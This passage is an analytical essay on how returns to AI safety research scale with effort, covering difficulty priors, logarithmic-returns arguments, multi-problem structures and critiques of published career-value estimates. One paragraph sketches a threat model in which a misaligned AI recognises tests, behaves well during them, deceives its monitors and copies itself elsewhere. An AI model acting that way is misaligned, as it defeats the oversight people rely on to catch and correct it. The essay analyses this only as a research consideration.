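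Expert opinion does little to narrow down the order of magnitude of AI safety's difficulty. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 36% of respondents called the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, and another 21% called it much harder. (The alignment problem is getting an AI system to do what people want, not merely what they literally asked for.) These answers only rank the problem against others, so they are compatible with a difficulty of 10,000 researcher-years or ten million.

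Outside data could help with one step, choosing α or the range. Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from a very broad class of problems already solved. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy did something similar in a report on artificial general intelligence. It put probability distributions over the amounts of research time, researchers and computing power required, chose their parameters by comparison with other cases and by common sense, and then updated on the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. The useful data would be the total effort each past problem took to solve, which semiconductor growth rates don't show. A sample of solved problems would also lean towards easy ones, since nobody knows the total for problems that are still open.

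### Best guesses

Many people reason about a problem's difficulty using a single estimate. The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) describes a common form of this reasoning. It holds that the world isn't on track to solve some problem, but our best guess is that a concentrated extra push would solve it, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on the push. The writer thinks people rarely state the argument so baldly, but suspects that it leads some of them to overestimate how likely they are to make the difference on AI.

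Suppose that other people will contribute 90,000 researcher-years by the deadline, that the best guess at the difficulty is 100,000, and that a movement could add 20,000. Going by the best guess alone, the movement turns certain failure into certain success. With the log-uniform belief from the worked example, it raises the chance of success by

ln(110,000/90,000) / ln(1,000) ≈ 2.9%

and with the narrower bell curve by about 7%. The push may still be well worth making if the stakes are high enough, an attitude finm calls "moderate fatalism".

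Cotton-Barratt pointed out in a comment that a point estimate can also mislead in the other direction, and finm agreed. If the best guess is 300,000, the same push looks useless because it would bring the total to only 110,000. The log-uniform belief still gives the push a 2.9% chance of solving the problem, which may be easier than the best guess suggests.

finm gives a second warning, about multiplying averages in the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula. Imagine a sealed box that holds one of two puzzles, with equal probability. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about one half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth $250. It is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize and the good chance never occur together.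 AI safety may have some of this structure. If the worlds in which AI is most dangerous are also the ones in which making it safe is hardest, an average importance multiplied by an average tractability will overstate the value of research.

### Impossible problems and wrong approaches

The log-uniform and Pareto beliefs both assume that enough effort would solve the problem, but Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible. Before work starts, allowing for this only scales down the chance of success. If there is a 20% chance that the problem is impossible, each doubling in the worked example adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 10. The allowance matters more after a long failure, because failure is evidence of impossibility. After 10,000 researcher-years without success, the chance that the problem is impossible has risen from 20% to 27%,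 and the next doubling has an 11% chance of success instead of 15%. After 100,000, the chance that it is impossible is 43%, and the next doubling has a 17% chance of success instead of 30%.

Some theoretical work suggests that parts of the problem are infeasible. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies a formal model in which people and AI systems must agree. It proves that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across too many tasks or too many agents, and that alignment becomes much more feasible when there are few tasks. The result rules out an efficient guarantee for an ambitious version of the goal in this model, but researchers could still succeed at a narrower version.

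Failure may also mean that researchers have been trying the wrong thing. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a solver who divides effort among several approaches, each either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Difficulty in this model is a rate of success, not a threshold. A solver who sees no result can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

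In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem. With these values, as a solver works on a single approach without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%, then drifts back towards 50%. It falls because the solver becomes nearly sure that the approach is flawed, and failure with a flawed approach isn't evidence of how hard the problem is. In the threshold model, by contrast, every failed researcher-year counts as proof of greater difficulty. If most of a field's first 10,000 researcher-years went into one mistaken idea, the 15% chance of solving the problem in the next doubling doesn't follow.

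Wu also shows that a solver who knows how difficult the problem is should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. A solver who doesn't know should alternate between starting new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, because failure on a second approach makes it more likely that the first was sound and the problem is hard. The value of another researcher therefore depends on which approach they join and how much work others have already done on it, which a single total for E leaves out.

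When "hard" means impossible, the breadth of the search matters most. In the same example, but with no chance of solving a hard problem, exhausting one approach raises the probability that the problem is impossible from 50% to 80%, and exhausting three raises it to 98%. The solver in Wu's model eventually stops looking for new approaches if hard problems are impossible, but never stops if they are only slow to solve.

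### Floors, partial progress and unnoticed success

Sometimes people know that a problem will take at least a certain amount of work. Cotton-Barratt considers a task that combines a part of radically unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part. In AI safety, the predictable part might be testing a method on many systems once someone has found it. If that testing takes 5,000 researcher-years, on top of an unknown part that follows the log-uniform belief from the worked example, then going from 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years adds no chance of finishing. The next doubling adds 28 percentage points and the one after that adds 14, and the gains from later doublings approach the usual 10.

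A known upper limit on the work required has the opposite effect. If a slow but certain method would solve the problem in 100,000 researcher-years, all the probability above that figure moves down to it, and doubling the work from 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success by 43 percentage points.

For AI safety as a whole, the least realistic assumption is that nothing is gained before the threshold. An imperfect method for detecting dangerous behaviour could prevent some accidents, and finm lists the value of a partial solution among the things the simple model leaves out. Suppose that half the total value arrives gradually, at 10% of that half per doubling, and the other half arrives at a threshold described by the narrower bell curve. The doubling from 3,000 researcher-years is worth 5.3% of the total, nearly all of it from the gradual half. Data from mature fields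 could be relevant to the gradual half, because that half improves as crop yields do. If the work consists of many separate problems, a different argument applies, based on how the problems vary in difficulty.

Partial progress is a poor guide to how far away the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt warns that nearly all the difficulty may lie in one sub-question. If so, we would learn little about the total difficulty from solving the others.

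The update after failure also assumes that researchers would have recognised success. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof but less so for AI safety, where a sound method might look no different from an unsound one until someone relies on it with a very capable system. If researchers had only an even chance of noticing a solution, then after 10,000 researcher-years without an announced success, there would be a 20% chance that they had already solved the problem, and the next doubling would have a 12% chance of producing the first solution. Accepting a method that doesn't work is probably more dangerous than missing one that does, because effort would then stop short of the threshold, and in the model, getting close to the threshold has no value.

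### Deadlines

So far the chance of success has depended only on the amount of effort. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* explains that when there is no deadline, extra work on a solvable problem mostly makes the solution arrive sooner. If 600 people are working on the problem when the solution comes, one researcher-year added earlier brings it forward by 1/600 of a year, or about 15 hours. The belief about difficulty affects this figure only by changing how many people we expect to be working on the problem by then. If the field keeps growing, that number will be larger for a harder problem.

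In his comments on finm's post, Cotton-Barratt said that this is often the right way to think about all-or-nothing problems, and that the main exceptions are problems that must be solved by a particular time. finm replied that the model had assumed such a deadline. Loss of control of AI looks like one of the exceptions, but the two views are compatible if the deadline is uncertain. If it has a 5% chance of falling in any given year, finding the solution 15 hours sooner has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of meeting a deadline that would otherwise have been missed.

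Uncertainty about the deadline also affects which scenarios deserve attention. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2015) argues for giving extra weight to scenarios in which people need the solution early, because less work gets done before an early deadline and diminishing returns then make an extra unit of work worth more. This holds under the log-uniform belief, but under the narrower bell curve extra work can be worth more when the deadline is later. Suppose the stock is 3,000 researcher-years now and will reach 20,000 in ten years. Under the bell curve, an extra researcher-year is nearly six times as valuable if the deadline is in ten years as if it is now, because the current total is almost certainly far short of the threshold.

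## Why a field of many problems might show logarithmic returns

A single problem of unknown difficulty has logarithmic returns only in expectation, because the actual benefit comes in one jump. In a field of a hundred problems, the actual returns could be roughly logarithmic too, because if the difficulties vary widely, the solutions come at different times and their small jumps add up to a total that looks smooth. Cotton-Barratt makes this argument in the theoretical companion to his essay on the "law of logarithmic returns". The law is that in an area with many disparate problems, returns tend to vary with the logarithm of the resources invested, over a reasonable range. Unlike with the single-problem model, people can check its prediction against a historical record.

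### Easy problems and hard problems

In the model, each problem has its own difficulty and its own benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes that

- the difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude;
- harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones;
- no single discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

He also wants the problems to be one-off and not too similar to each other.

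A field might have thirty equally valuable problems, of which ten take about 10 researcher-years each, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest would spend 100 researcher-years on the first ten, 1,000 on the next ten and 10,000 on the last ten. Each group takes ten times as much work as the last and gives the same benefit, so each doubling of total effort solves about three more problems on average.

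The same reasoning applies outside research. Cotton-Barratt uses it to explain why quality of life seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of consumption: people buy cheap improvements, such as clean drinking water, before expensive ones, such as a mansion. The inference to AI safety requires a mechanism this general. But we can't tell from a logarithmic record alone which mechanism produced it, since the record would look similar if scientists were running into the limits of their instruments, as Rescher proposes.

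### The order of work

The shape of the curve also depends on which problems researchers tackle first. Cotton-Barratt considers three orders:

- best ratio first, in which researchers always take the problem with the highest benefit per unit of effort;
- easiest first, which makes sense if they know how hard the problems are but not how valuable;
- all in parallel, with equal effort on every unsolved problem, which makes sense if they know neither.

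He expects real fields to fall somewhere between the first order and the last, since researchers know something about their problems but not everything. (For researchers who know the benefits but not the difficulties, he conjectures that the best plan is to work on everything at once, in proportion to the benefits.)

Solving the problems with the best ratios of benefit to difficulty first gives roughly logarithmic returns only if benefits vary less widely than difficulties. Suppose four problems each take 10 researcher-years, and their benefits are 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. Solving the best two captures 99% of the total benefit, and the next doubling of effort adds the remaining 1%, so returns diminish much faster than logarithmically.

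Cotton-Barratt tested the parallel order with a simple spreadsheet model of 100 problems with equal benefits. The easiest problem takes 1 unit of effort and each later one takes 1.05 times as much as the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units and all 100 take about 2,610. Because the benefits are equal, taking the problems with the best ratio of benefit to effort first is the same as taking the easiest first. The table compares his counts for parallel work with the easiest-first results calculated from the same difficulties.

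| Effort spent | Solved, easiest first | Effort for the next one | Solved, in parallel | Effort for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

Under a logarithmic rule, going from 1,000 units of effort to 2,000 should halve the marginal return. Solving the easiest problems first comes very close to this, since the next problem takes 98 units instead of 50. When work on the problems proceeds in parallel, the marginal return falls only by a factor of about 1.4, because each solved problem frees effort for the others, which have already received a good deal of work. With 200 problems on the same scale, Cotton-Barratt gets a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic 2.

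The discrepancy comes mostly from the field running out of problems. In the smaller field, 2,000 units is 77% of all the work, but in the larger one, whose hardest problem takes about 16,000 units, it is less than 1%. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the effect is an artefact of the model. He thinks it might apply to something like the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project with a definite end, but that most fields take up more questions as they grow. This is plausible, but it also undermines his derivation's assumption of a fixed list of problems. As long as work on hard problems keeps uncovering easy new ones, returns will fall more slowly than under a logarithmic model.

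Returns may also not be logarithmic if researchers change how they choose problems partway through, even if each method alone would give logarithmic returns. Suppose researchers in the 100-problem field work on the problems in parallel for the first 1,000 units, then learn which of the remaining problems are closest to a solution and take those first. They solve 35 problems with the next 1,000 units, compared with 14 if they had worked easiest first from the start.

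### When opportunities follow a power law

Another way to derive a returns curve is to ask how much money or effort could be spent at each level of cost-effectiveness. The forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that this amount follows a power law, with a few excellent opportunities and a great many poor ones. If q is cost-effectiveness, the amount available at each level is proportional to q^p, where p is below −1. A funder who takes the best opportunities first then finds that

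marginal value ∝ E^(−η), with η = −1/(p + 1)

where E is total spending so far. Economists call such a curve isoelastic, meaning that each doubling of E reduces marginal value by the same percentage. A p of −2 gives an η of 1, which is the logarithmic curve. For η below 1, marginal value falls more slowly and total benefit grows as E^(1 − η). An η of 1 or more can't hold from the very beginning, as a commenter noted, because it would make the first opportunity infinitely valuable.

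The logarithm is therefore one case in a family of curves. It arises when halving the required cost-effectiveness exactly doubles the total a funder could spend. Cotton-Barratt commented that he had assumed a different distribution, in which opportunities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The writer replied that his 100 problems, converted to cost-effectiveness, are the inverse-square case with p = −2, and Cotton-Barratt agreed.

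They didn't settle which exponent is realistic. Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his own model for the difficulty of important breakthroughs, but thought a Pareto distribution might suit opportunities to fund research, because a funder who advertises can find plenty of mediocre work to pay for. The exponent can also change if harder problems are worth more. If the benefit of solving a problem is proportional to its difficulty to the power s, with s less than 1, then η is 1 − s, and each doubling of effort is worth 2^s times as much as the one before.

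Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has used two of these curves. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021) gives an η of 0.375 for the opportunities found by GiveWell, an organisation that recommends evidence-backed health charities. With that η, doubling the funding lowers marginal cost-effectiveness by 23%, compared with 50% on a logarithmic curve. A 32-fold increase lowers it to about 1/4 of its starting level, compared with 1/32 on a logarithmic curve. For research and advocacy, Favaloro and Berger had "a prior that returns tend to be more like logarithmic". The Pareto post quotes the grantmaker as later describing its view of grantmaking returns as "logarithmic by default".

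Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, explained the difference partly by what the money buys. Many of GiveWell's marginal recommendations deliver health commodities that can scale, while research and advocacy depend more on people. Other donors also pay for many of GiveWell's best opportunities, so returns to the grantmaker's own money diminish more slowly. For example, if a funder gives $100 million and others give $300 million, doubling the funder's grants raises the total by a quarter. The marginal value then falls by 8% with GiveWell's exponent and by 20% under logarithmic returns. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) still describes GiveWell's curve as flatter than its own.

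None of this is much evidence about AI safety, because the 0.375 figure describes global health charities and the logarithm was a prior. According to the Pareto post, the grantmaker cites Cotton-Barratt's model to support the logarithm. An analyst who cites both his theory and the grantmaker's practice as support for logarithmic returns would therefore largely be counting the same argument twice.

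### Does AI safety meet the assumptions?

The easiest assumption to accept is that problems vary widely in difficulty, since some safety tasks take a small team a few months and others have no solution in sight. But logarithmic returns also require hard problems to be about as common, per order of magnitude of difficulty, as easy ones. The field has done a little over 3,000 researcher-years of technical work, so it can have finished at most three problems that take 1,000 researcher-years each. Its history can't show how many more problems there are of that size, or of 10,000 researcher-years.

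Benefits seem less likely to be unrelated to difficulty. In AI safety, it is plausible that the hardest breakthroughs have the biggest benefits, although Cotton-Barratt says that the simplest ones sometimes do. Finding a way to check the goals of a system more capable than its overseers is probably harder than stopping a chatbot from repeating dangerous instructions, and worth more. If s were 0.5, the sixth doubling of effort would be worth 5.7 times as much as the first. Some of the work also has to be repeated, because developers have to test each new model.

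The most disputable assumption is that no discovery is far more valuable than the others. Where one is, Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model, or perhaps using a hybrid. A discovery can also matter because other solutions are worthless without it, in which case the total benefit is no longer the sum of each solution's separate benefit.

### One problem or many

Suppose AI safety consists of five problems. The difficulty of each follows an independent log-uniform belief between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and the field always divides its effort equally among them. The chance of solving any one of them then rises by 10 percentage points per doubling. What this does to total risk depends on how the problems are related, and four possibilities are:

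- Separate risks: each solution removes a fifth of the total risk, whatever happens to the others.
- Layers: each solution halves whatever risk remains.
- One central problem: each solution is worth a fifth, but the other four count only if researchers solve the central one.
- All needed: there is no benefit until researchers have solved all five.

The table gives the expected reduction in risk from each doubling, in percentage points of the original risk.

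| Doubling that starts at (total researcher-years) | Separate risks | Layers | One central problem | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | 13 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 12,000 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 24,000 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 48,000 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 13 |

Only separate risks give a truly logarithmic curve. With layers, each doubling removes 26% to 32% of the remaining risk, which is closer to the relative model. With a central problem, later doublings are worth more than earlier ones. If all five solutions are necessary, the next doubling is worth a twentieth of what it is for separate risks. The beliefs about difficulty are the same in every column.

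One reason to treat AI safety as many problems is that AI could cause many kinds of harm. Better protection against someone using AI to design a weapon lowers risk even if nobody knows how to control a much more capable system. Several safeguards can also protect against the same disaster. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) describes a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in which the chance that a disaster causes extinction is a product of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that it originates and the chance that it then scales up. Halving any one of these halves the product, if the others stay the same.

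The opposing view is strongest on that proviso. Unlike a flood, a capable AI system with the wrong goals might look for gaps in the defences against it. If it can recognise tests and behave well during them, deceive its monitors and copy itself elsewhere, one failure could defeat several layers together. Reliably controlling what such a system is trying to do would be the central problem, and much of the other work would depend on it. Partial measures might still give people more time or catch weaker systems, so "worth nothing without it" is an exaggeration, but the value of those measures would be far from independent.

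Others could reasonably argue that several problems are indispensable and none is central. Developers may need to specify what they want from a system, train it to have those aims reliably, and verify that the training worked. Excellent verification doesn't help if every system fails it, and good training is hard to rely on if nobody can confirm the result. In the five-problem example, the first 3,000 researcher-years give only about a 0.1% chance of having everything needed. After that, each extra researcher-year is more valuable than the one before until the total reaches about 27,000, because progress on one problem raises the value of progress on the others.

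These views also lead to different advice about where a new researcher should work. If the risks are separate and have received equal effort so far, an extra researcher does the same amount of good on any of the five problems. If one problem is central, an extra researcher at a stock of 3,000 researcher-years does about eight times as much good there as on any of the others. A field-wide effort stock can't show this difference, just as it can't show the split between approaches in Wu's model. *Concave and convex altruism* explains that diminishing returns usually favour dividing resources among several options. But when success needs every part and little is in place, returns to the whole effort can increase, and a funder may do better to support all the parts of one programme heavily than to give a little to many programmes.

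AI safety probably contains some of each structure. Misuse and accidents with present systems look most like separate risks. The analogy with medicine fits them fairly well, because a treatment for one disease helps patients whether or not anyone cures another. For loss of control over much more capable systems, the central-problem and all-needed views are at least as credible as the separate-risks view, and steady progress in medicine or agriculture is a poor guide. Someone who thought separate risks and all five being needed were equally likely would value the next doubling at about 5 percentage points, and the doubling from 48,000 researcher-years at more than 11.

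## How cause prioritizers valued an extra AI safety researcher

Estimating the value of one more AI safety researcher requires knowing the shape and scale of the returns curve. The shape determines how fast marginal value falls as total effort grows, and the scale determines how much risk doubling that effort removes. Data from mature fields could in principle help with both. Effective altruists have published estimates of a researcher's value since at least 2015, but most took the shape from arguments about ignorance and the scale from a guess.

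### Early AI against late AI

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked how safety researchers should divide their work between two scenarios. In the early scenario, people have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and in the late one it arrives after 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone at the time thought the late scenario much more likely, which seems to favour preparing for it. But diminishing returns favour working on the early scenario, because less total work gets done before an early deadline.

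His direct-value model weighs these considerations against each other. He took the chance of success to be roughly linear in the logarithm of all the work a problem receives before people need the solution. If r is that total, p is the probability of facing the scenario and n is a discount for how relevant today's work will be by then, extra work is worth p · n/r, and

early ÷ late = (p_early/p_late) · (n_early/n_late) · (r_late/r_early)

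That model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much others do later. His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in everything done so far remains a 1% increase until the deadline. On a logarithmic curve, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so r drops out. The comparison then depends on h, the work each problem has already received:

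early ÷ late = (p_early/p_late) · (h_late/h_early)

He collected the inputs from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

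With the median estimates, the direct-value model gives 0.22 · 1.5 · 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for late AI. The growth model gives 0.22 · 3 = 0.66, which makes work for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that the models weakly support giving more attention to early AI. But the results vary widely with the inputs. In the direct-value model, early work is worth an eighth as much as late work with the lowest estimates and about 150 times as much with the highest.

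Neither model uses data from mature fields. The logarithm rests on the claim that people have very little idea how hard either problem is. The scale cancels, so the ratio is the same whether a doubling removes 1% or 10% of the risk, as long as the figure applies to both scenarios. In an appendix he allows the scales to differ, but argues that this matters little. Even if the difficulty of one problem might span six orders of magnitude and that of the other only three, the ratio changes by a factor of two.

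The shape of the returns curve doesn't cancel out, and the report ends with a warning that the logarithm "was doing quite a bit of work" in its models. Suppose marginal value falls with the square root of total effort instead of in proportion to it, as on one of the isoelastic curves from the previous section. A tenfold difference in total work then counts for a factor of only 3.2, and the direct-value model gives 1.04, practically a tie. In the growth model, a 1% increase becomes worth more when the total is larger, and the advantage of late-AI work rises from 1.5 to 4.8. With these results, the models would no longer support shifting towards early AI. Records from mature fields could help here, because some of them can be used to distinguish square-root returns from logarithmic ones.

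The probabilities matter just as much. Someone who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the following fifty years would replace 0.22 with 1. The logarithmic models would then favour early-AI work by factors of 15 and 3.

### Asking people about a doubling

An interactive tool from 2015 used the same reasoning to answer an absolute question: how likely is it that one person, by joining the AI safety community, averts an existential catastrophe? (That means human extinction or something comparably permanent.) Users estimate

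- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that others will do;
- the size of the safety research community by the time people develop such systems;
- the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling this community would avert.

A user might estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that the community has 5,000 people, and that doubling it would cut the risk by a tenth, or one percentage point. Each of the 5,000 extra people would then have, on average, a 1 in 500,000 chance of averting catastrophe. On a logarithmic curve, the first extra person's chance would be higher, about 1 in 350,000.

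The answer is absolute, so the scale no longer cancels and the user has to supply it. The makers argued that people can intuit the effect of a doubling more easily than their own chance of saving the world. They expected the results to be accurate to within a few orders of magnitude. One early user replied that he used to be confused about the final probability and was now confused about two of the inputs instead. Another pointed out that early work is probably worth more per person than later work, so dividing by the eventual size of the community is wrong. The makers thought this would change the result by less than a factor of ten, because a community that is larger at the end has usually been larger along the way.

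They also suggested a benchmark of 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence over the future, so a chance much worse than that suggests that a person could use their share of influence better elsewhere. The example above exceeds the benchmark by a factor of 20,000. It would still exceed it if doubling the community averted 0.001% of bad outcomes instead of 10%. Nearly any answer to the third question therefore counts in favour of a career in AI safety, and the benchmark gives users no reason to check their answer.

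### Where 5 to 10% per doubling came from

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) found only one earlier attempt to calculate the value of a safety career, a 2022 table by Jordan Taylor that gives the expected value under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. For the scenarios in which safety work plausibly matters, Taylor assumed the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, then divided by the expected number of people in the field.

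A commenter objected that this is the average value of a researcher, not the marginal value, since 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people have. The commenter preferred to divide the credit among doublings of the field's cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, with each doubling removing some percentage of the risk. If the next doubling reduced risk by 5 to 10% in relative terms, the commenter added, the results could be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller.

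The figure used later comes from that remark. The commenter offered it as a supposition, to show roughly how much the correction would matter, and cited no data from semiconductors, medicine or anything else. It also isn't independent of the estimate it was meant to correct. If each doubling of the stock of researcher-years cuts the remaining risk by 5%, adding one researcher-year to a stock of E removes 0.074/E of that risk. At 10%, it removes 0.15/E. Taylor's method gives 0.10/E for the same stock. Taylor's guess therefore falls within the commenter's range, but their closeness isn't evidence for either.

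Taylor accepted the objection and added a correction based on exponential decay, with the rate set by the user's opinion of what halving the field would do. Returns diminish much faster under this correction than on a logarithmic curve. For example, if half the field would achieve 60% as much as the whole field, exponential decay implies that the next doubling adds 44% of what the field achieves now, the one after that 29%, and the third 7%. People discussing the same table had used constant, logarithmic-style and exponentially declining returns without any data to choose between them.

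Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down a production function for talent. Returns might be logarithmic on average, but the true curve could have odd bends and stretches of increasing returns. One researcher might be a hundred times better than anyone else and still be unable to make AI safe alone, while an organisation built around that researcher might succeed. Someone might also think that every current approach is useless, so that seven more doublings of talent along a fixed curve would achieve almost nothing, and still believe that a particular arrangement of a hundred times as much talent would succeed.

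This objection is hard to answer by guessing more carefully. Averaging over many possible curves gives a smooth curve, as averaging over difficulty thresholds does, but a new researcher still joins a field at one point on one curve.

### A hundredfold range

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* comes closest to bounding the scale. Its lower bound is a problem that needs a thousand times the resources for a 10% chance of success. At the upper bound, ten times more tractable than the baseline, doubling the resources would solve the problem almost completely, and the author thinks people rarely find important problems more tractable than that. On this view, a doubling is worth between 1% and 100% of the problem. AI safety can't be near the top of that range, since technical headcount has doubled about four times since 2010. Even so, a range from 1%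 to, say, 30% leaves the value of a researcher uncertain by a factor of thirty.

In a footnote, the author cites Cotton-Barratt's arguments for logarithmic returns and data on how long mathematicians take to prove conjectures. Mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, and the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, so returns to mathematical effort look roughly logarithmic. Unlike semiconductor growth rates, this is a record of people solving problems. But if the constant percentage is of the conjectures still open, the record supports the relative model. Suppose mathematicians prove 1% of open conjectures a year and their numbers double every 20 years. They then prove 18% of the remaining conjectures in the time it takes their numbers to double. The number of mathematicians is also a loose measure of the effort spent on any one conjecture,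 because the stock of conjectures may grow too. And a proof rate in mathematics doesn't provide an estimate of what doubling AI safety work would achieve.

When a reader asked whether the post assumed its conclusion, the author replied that it assumed something which implies the conclusion, namely that tractability changes little with neglectedness. That is a fair description, so the hundredfold range is only as reliable as the logarithmic model it is based on.

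Commenters tested the lower bound with the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. One argued that the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is obviously below 100% and probably above 1%, because the student might find some trick. Another replied that the chance could reasonably be below 1% if the student had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. Whether the same is true of AI safety depends on how many new tools researchers can still borrow or invent.

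The post excludes problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, such as teleportation. A commenter quoted a description of MIRI as seeing no promising angle of attack on the core of the AI problem. If MIRI is right, AI safety is one of these exceptions and the 1% floor doesn't apply to it. Another reader, making a related point about very neglected causes, said he had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund, so the first doublings of money there might have achieved nothing.

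### A calculator that answers in dollars

Hazem was a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between AI safety research and starting a company and donating the profits. He built a calculator to estimate how much he would have to donate to GiveWell's charities to match a career in safety, and tried to keep every assumption modest.

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A figure he credited to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
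| Relative risk reduction per doubling of cumulative research | 5% | The comment on Taylor's table |
| His share of the field's work | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years | Working years, adjusted for productivity |
| Part of his work that nobody else would do | 30% | His own judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and extinction risk |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |

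His share is small because he expected to graduate in 2029 and thought artificial general intelligence would end his useful career around 2033, which leaves 3.6 working years. He counted himself as 0.30 of an average researcher for the first two years and 0.70 for the rest. The 0.30 comes from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produce 15% of the output. The calculator therefore uses evidence from established fields, but that evidence measures how much individual researchers differ and doesn't show how a field's returns diminish.

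Most of the 90 billion people have not been born yet. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected number of future births is about 165 billion. He halved that because a catastrophe might not be permanent, then added people alive today to get roughly 90 billion.

If f is the share of AI risk that the whole field removes, his expected contribution is

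0.75% · f · (1.7/15,000) · 30% · 90 billion lives

He values the career at $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. He estimates that donations to GiveWell keep about 74% of their face value, because AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people a donor had saved. Matching the career therefore takes $18.4 million in donations, or $5.1 million a year over 3.6 years.

The size of f depends on the 5% figure. "Nobody has measured it empirically," he writes, and for now he will "have to make it up". He asks readers for a better number. In a comment he also describes it as 7% per doubling of staff, but the post applies it to cumulative research, and the two aren't interchangeable during a hiring boom.

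One of his sensitivity tests is inconsistent with the rest. Lowering the catastrophe risk from 0.75% to 0.38%, the median of a panel of superforecasters (people with strong records on real-world forecasting questions), halves the result to about $2.5 million a year, as expected. But he reports that lowering the risk reduction per doubling from 5% to 3% cuts it to $1 million, when proportional scaling would give about $3 million. He probably entered or read 3% as the total reduction, which would correspond to only about 1% per doubling. Putting 3,400 lives into the formula above gives an f of about 15%, close to the 14% that three doublings at 5% would remove. If f itself were 3%, the answer would be almost exactly $1 million. In the post's list of reasons to reject AI safety, "less than 3%" is also the effect of the entire field.

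A larger problem with the same reconstruction is that multiplying f by one person's share of all researcher-years gives the average value of a researcher, not the marginal value. The comment on Taylor's table was meant to correct this same error. With a stock of 15,000 researcher-years and a 5% reduction per doubling, the marginal figure is 7.4%, but the calculator seems to use about 15%. Using 7.4% would halve the result to roughly $2.5 million a year.

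In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out a much bigger error in the other direction. The group's published estimate of the risk, from 2022, was 25%, and no member's estimate had been as low as 0.75%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and could no longer say where the 0.75% came from. He had also cited a Samotsvety timeline from January 2026 that doesn't exist; the real one dates from January 2023. He added a notice that other numbers were likely to be wrong but otherwise left the article unchanged, and said he could endorse it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33, to about $170 million a year. Readers could find this mistake because Samotsvety had published its forecast, but a mistake of the same size in the 5% would be much harder to find.

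### A model that uses measured productivity

Research funding in general is easier to value. Davidson's *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), written for Open Philanthropy, used data from Bloom and colleagues to estimate how much good an extra dollar of ordinary research and development does.

He starts with a toy example in which the world spends about $2 trillion a year on research, which raises productivity by 1% a year. Another $20 billion would fund 1% more research for one year, so productivity would grow by 1.01% that year and everyone's income would be 0.01% higher afterwards. For 8 billion people over 50 years, this does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for one year.

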